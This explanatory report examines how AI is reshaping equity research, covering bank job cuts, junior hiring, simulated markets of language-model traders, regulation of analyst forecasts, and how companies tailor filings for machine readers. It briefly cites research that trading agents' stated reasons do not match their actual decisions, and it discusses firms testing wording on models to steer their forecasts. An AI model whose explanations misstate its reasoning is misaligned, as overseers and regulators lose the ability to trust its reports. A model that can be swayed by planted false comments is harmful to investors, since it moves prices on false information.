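Berenberg made the clearest recent link between AI and equity research job cuts. In early November 2026, it cut about 40 people, including about 30 from an equity research team of roughly 100, according to Butcher (2026), in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research*. These numbers do not come from the bank, but its spokesperson gave AI as a reason, saying that Berenberg was integrating the technology into its research and adjusting "our team structures to reflect this technological evolution".

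The bank also had other reasons to save money. Its profit fell to €20 million in 2025, from an average of €82 million over the previous decade, although it made about €40 million in the first half of 2026. It had replaced several managers during the year, after German regulators raised concerns about its past accounts. Ghose, who lists these problems, attributes much of the decision to the bank's own strategy. Berenberg also specialises in European shares, which many investors consider a backwater.

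Berenberg had made a similar cut before language models were in use. In November 2018 it removed 34 people from a research team of around 130, mainly lower-rated analysts and those writing on broad themes, according to Euromoney's *Equities*. The bank said it was returning its equities staff to early 2017 levels after fast growth, eFinancialCareers (2018) reported. The 2018 cut was 26 percent of the team and the 2026 cut about 30 percent, so a cut of this size can happen without a new technology.

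The number of companies Berenberg covers over the next year would help to show whether AI has replaced the analysts. Berenberg says on its website that it covers more than 800 European companies, or about eight for each of the 100 analysts. If the remaining 70 still cover 800 companies, or more than eleven each, AI may well be doing some of the work. If the total falls to 560, which is still eight per analyst, the bank has reduced its business.

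Press reports about AI and "bank analysts" are often about investment-banking analysts rather than equity analysts. Investment-banking analysts are usually recent graduates who prepare financial models and presentations for mergers and share sales, while an equity analyst may have followed the same industry for twenty years. S&P Global reported that the 12 largest investment banks had 17,400 revenue-generating staff in their investment-banking divisions in June 2024, down from 18,400 at the end of 2021. It attributed these cuts, which did not involve equity analysts, to a slowdown after the hiring spree of 2021.

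Announcements of bank-wide job cuts provide even less evidence about equity research. Barclays said in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5 percent of its workforce, as it expands its use of AI. But *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the cuts were in support functions such as software development. It also cites figures showing that AI was the reason employers gave most often for job cuts in 2026. Such reasons deserve some scepticism, since employers would rather attribute cuts to modernisation than to a loss of clients.

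### What the industry expects

In 2026 the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body whose members include hedge funds, asked investment professionals which jobs generative AI would affect. Seventy-four percent of respondents chose portfolio managers, who decide what a fund buys, as the safest, and none chose them as the most exposed. Toulon's *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* reports that respondents considered administrative staff the most exposed, with investment analysts close behind. The survey concerns buy-side analysts and records opinions about their future, not actual job losses.

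Other surveys are more optimistic. In a poll by the software company Clearwater Analytics, 61 percent of asset managers said they expect AI to make their own jobs more secure, according to Investment Week's *Majority of asset managers believe AI will enhance job security* (2026). People may be more confident about their own jobs than about their colleagues', and Clearwater has an interest in reassuring asset managers because it sells software to investment firms.

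BCG's *Rebuilding Asset Management for an AI-First World* predicts that funds could redeploy 50 to 65 percent of the analyst capacity that junior staff traditionally supply, with analysts moving from gathering data to meeting managers. This is a consulting firm's forecast, and redeploying capacity is not the same as cutting jobs. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) comes closer to measuring current behavior. Among leaders in asset management and private equity, 71 percent said AI agents had changed how they hire entry-level staff, and 54 percent said the same about experienced staff. That could mean fewer recruits or recruits with different skills.

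### Hiring fewer juniors

Junior analysts do much of the reading and spreadsheet work that AI now does, and they learn the job through that work. AIMA's report raises the concern that funds may need new ways to give future portfolio managers that experience. A headhunter told Butcher that research would become harder for juniors and that senior analysts would find 2027 easier.

In *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, Adams (2026) argues against cutting trainees. A trainee's salary also pays for the years of experience that produce a senior employee, so a chief executive who cuts trainees saves money now but leaves a successor short of senior staff. Adams is writing about investment banking, but his argument applies equally to research. He coaches people who want jobs in finance, so he has a stake in banks continuing to hire.

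He also reports opposing views from two people who run banks. One thinks banks need fewer juniors because AI can now do most of their tasks. The other says he would hire twice as many analysts if AI made them twice as productive, because each would bring in more business. The second view is plausible for a bank with more potential deals than its staff can handle, but less convincing for European equity research, where clients have been cutting their budgets for years.

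Adams cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills usually expected of senior staff, such as leadership. Openings for those more demanding roles grew 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell 10 percent. These figures are evidence that employers want more from beginners, but they cover the whole economy and don't show what happened in equity research.

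Research teams seem to be becoming more experienced. In China, brokers cut support posts first, and the number of research staff with more than five years' experience rose by 12 percent in 2025. McGraw Hill says that the big banks cut entry-level analysts in particular. But AI seems to improve the forecasts of inexperienced analysts most, which should make them more attractive to hire.

How many juniors a bank can safely do without depends on how many senior analysts it will need. A bank with 20 senior analysts, a tenth of whom leave each year, has to replace two a year. If half of its trainees become senior after five years, it has to hire four trainees a year. If AI lets 16 senior analysts do the work of 20, as in the cost example, it has to hire only about three.

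If the bank instead cuts hiring to two trainees a year in 2027, its senior team stays at 20 until 2031, because earlier recruits are still moving up. From 2032 only one trainee a year becomes senior. By 2036 the bank has fewer than the 16 senior analysts it needs and has to hire the rest from a competitor that kept training its own. If its competitors made the same cut, there are few to hire.

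## What widespread machine forecasting could do to markets

If banks employ fewer analysts, more investors will depend on machine forecasts, and many of those forecasts may come from the same few models. No market works this way yet. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in one survey have generative AI in production but give it little autonomy. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) notes that AI-driven investing is not yet a major share of trading. Most of the evidence on how machine forecasting would affect markets therefore comes from theory and simulated markets.

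### A simulated market of language-model traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used language models as traders in a simulated market for a single share. The group includes the MIT economist Andrew Lo. The share's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two-thirds. In each round, every model sees recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an estimate of the true value that contains some random error. It then decides how many shares to buy or sell. The other traders buy and sell at random. After each round,

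new price = old price + *δ* × (shares bought − shares sold) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of traders and *δ* is how easily trading moves the price.

The researchers varied the share of traders that were language models from none to all, using one model at a time. The higher that share, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

This result follows almost directly from the simulation's design. Suppose a proportion *s* of the traders are models, and each orders *λ* shares for every dollar between the price and the true value. Each round then closes a fraction *s* × *δ* × *λ* of that gap. If *δ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1.5, the market closes 15 percent of the gap per round when 20 percent of traders are models, and 75 percent when all of them are. The models didn't have to forecast anything, because the simulation gave them a nearly correct estimate of the true value.

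By the same arithmetic, agreement can cause problems. If the fraction is above 1, the price overshoots the true value, and if it is above 2, the swings grow with every round. Ross and colleagues write that model traders improved the average price but made the worst moments more unstable, but they give no figures for this.

In a second experiment, every model trader also received eight comments a round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the value jumps to $120, a trader that accepts the comments values the share at about $92 to $96 and sells at $100 when it should buy. The first two columns of figures below come from the market with accurate information and only model traders.

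| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Average pricing error | Orders in the right direction, false comments (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42 |

When the comments were ordinary, mixed market chatter, all orders went in the right direction. With the false comments, pricing errors grew as the proportion of models rose, and a market of only models did worse than a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, had the largest errors with good information because it traded most cautiously. It also most often sold when it should have bought.

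Ross and colleagues report that the pricing error with false comments was five to seven times that of the random traders, which is hard to reconcile with their design. A price stuck at $100 would be off from the true value by $10 on average, and a price that followed the comments exactly would be off by a little over $20, only about twice as much. The researchers may have meant five to seven times the models' own error with ordinary comments.

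The harm depends on the strong assumptions that every model reads the same false comments in every round and that nobody else in the market knows what the share is worth. In a real market, a fund that had done its own research could buy the underpriced share and push the price back up. The experiment is also small, with three runs for each condition.

Still, a widely used earnings forecast could have the same effect as the false comments. Suppose a vendor's model overestimates a company's annual EPS by 10 cents, the shares trade at 20 times earnings, and the model's customers do most of the trading. The shares will be about $2 too expensive until the company reports its earnings, and then all those customers will want to sell on the same morning.

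### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Investors could spread this risk by using models from several companies, if the models make different mistakes. To test this, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each order explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the rest matched between models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

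However many models' orders the researchers averaged, the variance of this remaining part could therefore fall only from 0.021, for a single model, to 0.010, so its typical size could shrink by at most about 31 percent. Herding limits the benefit of averaging analysts' forecasts in the same way.

The link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. The test also counts sensible agreement as a risk, such as when two models both buy because analysts have become more positive about a company. Klement takes the result to mean that a model will stick to its view as circumstances change, but the study compared different models in the same circumstances.

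Other evidence on how similarly AI forecasters behave is mixed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors. But the seven models that scored the same earnings calls often disagreed. Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models in a simulated market reliably act as value investors or momentum traders when told to, so two copies of one model can take opposite sides of a trade. Similar prompts can also make models all trade in the same direction.

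A market of machines might be no calmer than one of people. Lopez-Lira's simulated markets produced bubbles, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that AI traders show behavioural patterns familiar from research on human investors.

The rules that turn a forecast into a trade may matter more than the choice of model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates AI agents managing money for many clients. Mixing agents from different providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making their automated rules less synchronised did. If a million accounts all sell after a 10 percent fall, it hardly matters which model recommended the rule. Quantitative funds had a similar problem in August 2007, when many held the same positions and lost heavily within days as some of them sold.

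### Why somebody has to pay for information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information that costs money to gather. If they did, an investor could learn everything from the price and would have no reason to pay for research. But if nobody paid for research, prices would contain no information, and anyone who did pay for it could make a large profit. The market settles between these extremes, where the profit from research just covers its cost.

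In their model, some investors buy information at a cost *c* and the rest only look at the price. When both choices are equally attractive,

(variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price) / (variance for someone who bought the information) = *e*^(2*ac*),

where *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, the first investor faces 22 percent more variance than the second. If the cost falls by nine-tenths, the difference is only 2 percent.

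Machine forecasts make it cheaper to read company accounts, so share prices should come to reflect the accounts more fully. This helps people who invest without doing research, because they are less likely to overpay. It also means a fund can't expect to profit for long from an EPS forecast that its competitors can buy.

Visiting a factory or getting to know a company's managers hasn't become cheaper in the same way, and faster machines may make this work less profitable. Suppose a fund pays $30,000 a year towards an analyst who talks to the suppliers of Norbury Tools, the invented company from the earlier examples. The fund makes $50,000 by trading on what she learns before other investors work it out. If those investors' models can infer it within minutes from her questions on an earnings call, the fund might make only $20,000 and stop paying. The models would then lose the information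 too, because nobody would be asking the questions that revealed it.

Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault modelled a related problem in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2018). In their model, cheap, quick signals can reduce demand for slower, more accurate research, which can leave prices less informative in the long run.

Existing models depend on analysts, whose forecasts were the most important input to van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest. Losing analyst coverage also seems to hurt investors. Bryan Kelly and Alexander Ljungqvist (2012) studied companies that lost analysts because brokers closed their research departments for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. The companies' share prices fell, and the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors widened.

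The argument doesn't imply that analysts will disappear. As fewer people do original research, each discovery becomes more valuable, and at some point a fund will pay for such research again. But the fund may hire its own analyst and keep the findings private. Its trades would still move the share price towards the right level, while the public consensus forecast and the models trained on it would get worse.

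### Companies with few or no analysts

Cheaper analysis could also help companies that analysts neglect. If a machine can cover a small manufacturer for a few dollars, when a person would need several weeks, a handful of interested investors may be enough to justify the coverage. In Shanthikumar and Yoo's study, banks that invested in AI expanded their coverage, and LSEG already sells machine forecasts for companies that few or no analysts follow.

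A machine forecast may still be poor, as Gemini's mixed results in Poland showed. A model covering a company that analysts neglect has none of their questions or notes to use, so it relies mostly on what the company chooses to publish.

Machine forecasts could plausibly leave investors better informed about companies that no analysts cover, but this is mostly untested. More forecasts would not by themselves show that investors knew more. A good test would be to publish machine forecasts for a random half of a group of these companies and check whether their share prices became better at predicting later earnings than those of the other half.

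### How companies write for machines

Companies have already adapted their filings to simpler software. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang used automated downloads of a company's earlier filings to estimate how many machines would read its next one. Companies that expected more machine readers published filings that were easier for software to process.

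Companies whose filings were often read by software changed their wording. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors began using it to score filings automatically. An older list from Harvard counted words such as "liability" as negative, although they are routine in accounts. After 2011, these companies cut back on words from the new list more than on words that only the Harvard list treated as negative. A general wish to sound cheerful would not explain that difference. Voice-analysis software also rated these companies' managers as sounding more positive and excited on earnings calls.

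Replacing "loss" with a milder word is less likely to mislead a language model that reads the whole sentence. But GPT-4 Turbo favoured early sentences in press releases, so a company could still influence it by putting the best news first and the qualifications near the end.

Managers can also test draft wording on a model in a way they can't with an analyst. A company could give twenty versions of a paragraph to a popular model and publish the one that produces the most convenient forecast. If the wording typically moves the forecast by one cent, the best of twenty versions would move it by nearly two, which is enough to turn a small miss into a small beat.

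Managers often have reason to lower a model's forecast for the coming quarter, just as they have reason to guide analysts down. But gloomy wording could also lower the model's forecasts for later years and hurt the share price, so managers would ideally make the coming quarter look worse and later years look better.

A model trained on reported earnings can learn to correct for guidance that is always too low, but it has much less to learn from if a company misleads investors only once, just before its executives sell shares. No published study seems to have tested whether managers deliberately steer language models' EPS forecasts, or how well they could do it.

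### Who is responsible for a wrong forecast

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003) is the main US rule on analysts' published views. It followed news reports that some analysts privately disagreed with the research they published. Every research report that a broker distributes must include a statement by the analyst primarily responsible for it that the views are her own, and must disclose whether any of her pay depends on those views.

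The rule requires analysts to believe the opinions they sign. An analyst who checks a model's forecast and believes it doesn't break the rule if the forecast turns out to be wrong, but she probably does if she signs a machine-written opinion she doesn't hold. The SEC suspended an analyst for a year and fined him $100,000 for keeping a "buy" rating he privately disagreed with, according to Lofchie's *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation*.

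Under the 2003 text, if a report comes from a firm's quantitative model and no analyst is identified with it, the firm itself may certify that the views accurately reflect the model. A bank could argue that this covers a fully automated language model. However, the SEC added that if an analyst's pay depends on how the model performs, the results count as her own views and she has to certify them. The duty to certify also remains if analysts' names are removed from a report.

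The rule generally does not cover a statistical summary of many companies, research for fewer than fifteen people, or a document that stays inside the firm. It applies to brokers, dealers and certain people associated with them, so it may not cover a software company that sells forecasts directly to a hedge fund. If the fund loses money on a bad forecast, its contract with the software company will probably matter more than the rule.

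The European Union regulates investment recommendations under its 2014 Market Abuse Regulation and a more detailed regulation from 2016. Anyone who produces a recommendation for the public has to present it objectively and disclose conflicts of interest. Under the 2016 regulation, the producer must give the names and job titles of the people involved, clearly separate facts from estimates, and state the main assumptions behind any forecast. The producer must also be able to justify the recommendation if a regulator asks.

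That last duty may be hard to meet with a language model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites research showing that the reasons trading agents give do not reliably match the actual reasons for their decisions. A bank could file the model's explanation and still not know why it forecast $2.10. It would be safer to have an analyst rebuild the forecast from the stated assumptions and check that she gets the same number.

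China has the most specific recent text on AI in equity research. In October 2026 the Securities Association of China, the brokers' industry body, sent its members a report criticising analysts who had repeated AI-generated errors in public without checking them. The report calls for a ban on analysts directly adopting unverified data, opinions, market projections or conclusions from AI, and asks brokers to check AI output for truth, logic and compliance. The *Securities Times* (2026) describes these as recommendations for firms' reference, so they are not binding. In a column republished by Eastmoney, Li Jianfeng argues that the analyst who signs a report remains responsible for it and must re-examine the key assumptions when AI produces the earnings forecast.

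A check should catch mistakes like one the broker Founder Securities made in June 2026. Its property report described a meeting of China's State Council on June 7, 2026, but no such meeting took place that day. The *Economic Information Daily* (2026) found that the passage matched the official account of a meeting held exactly two years earlier. People in the industry suspected AI, but nobody has established the cause.

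Brokers now employ too few reviewers to check every report thoroughly. Chinese brokers published 205,503 reports in 2025 and had 308 quality reviewers, according to the *Securities Times*. That is about 667 reports per reviewer, or nearly three every working day. If reviewers had to trace each figure in an AI-assisted report to its source, they would have little time to question the forecast itself.

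International bodies have so far offered general guidance. IOSCO, which brings together securities regulators, listed investment research among the common uses of AI in its 2025 consultation report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, released a report with 12 recommended practices in October 2026 (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The June draft of that report covered accountability, explainability and human oversight, but did not create new international standards (Skadden, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). In the United States, the brokers' regulator FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (Mayer Brown, *FINRA Publishes 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025).

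Few of these rules penalise a forecast merely for being wrong, but the Shanghai Stock Exchange has moved in that direction for new share issues. In February 2026 it set standards for checking whether the profit forecasts in brokers' reports on the issuing companies came true, the *Economic Information Daily* reported. Such a check applies equally to analysts' and models' forecasts, and it gives brokers a reason to find out which are more accurate before publishing.
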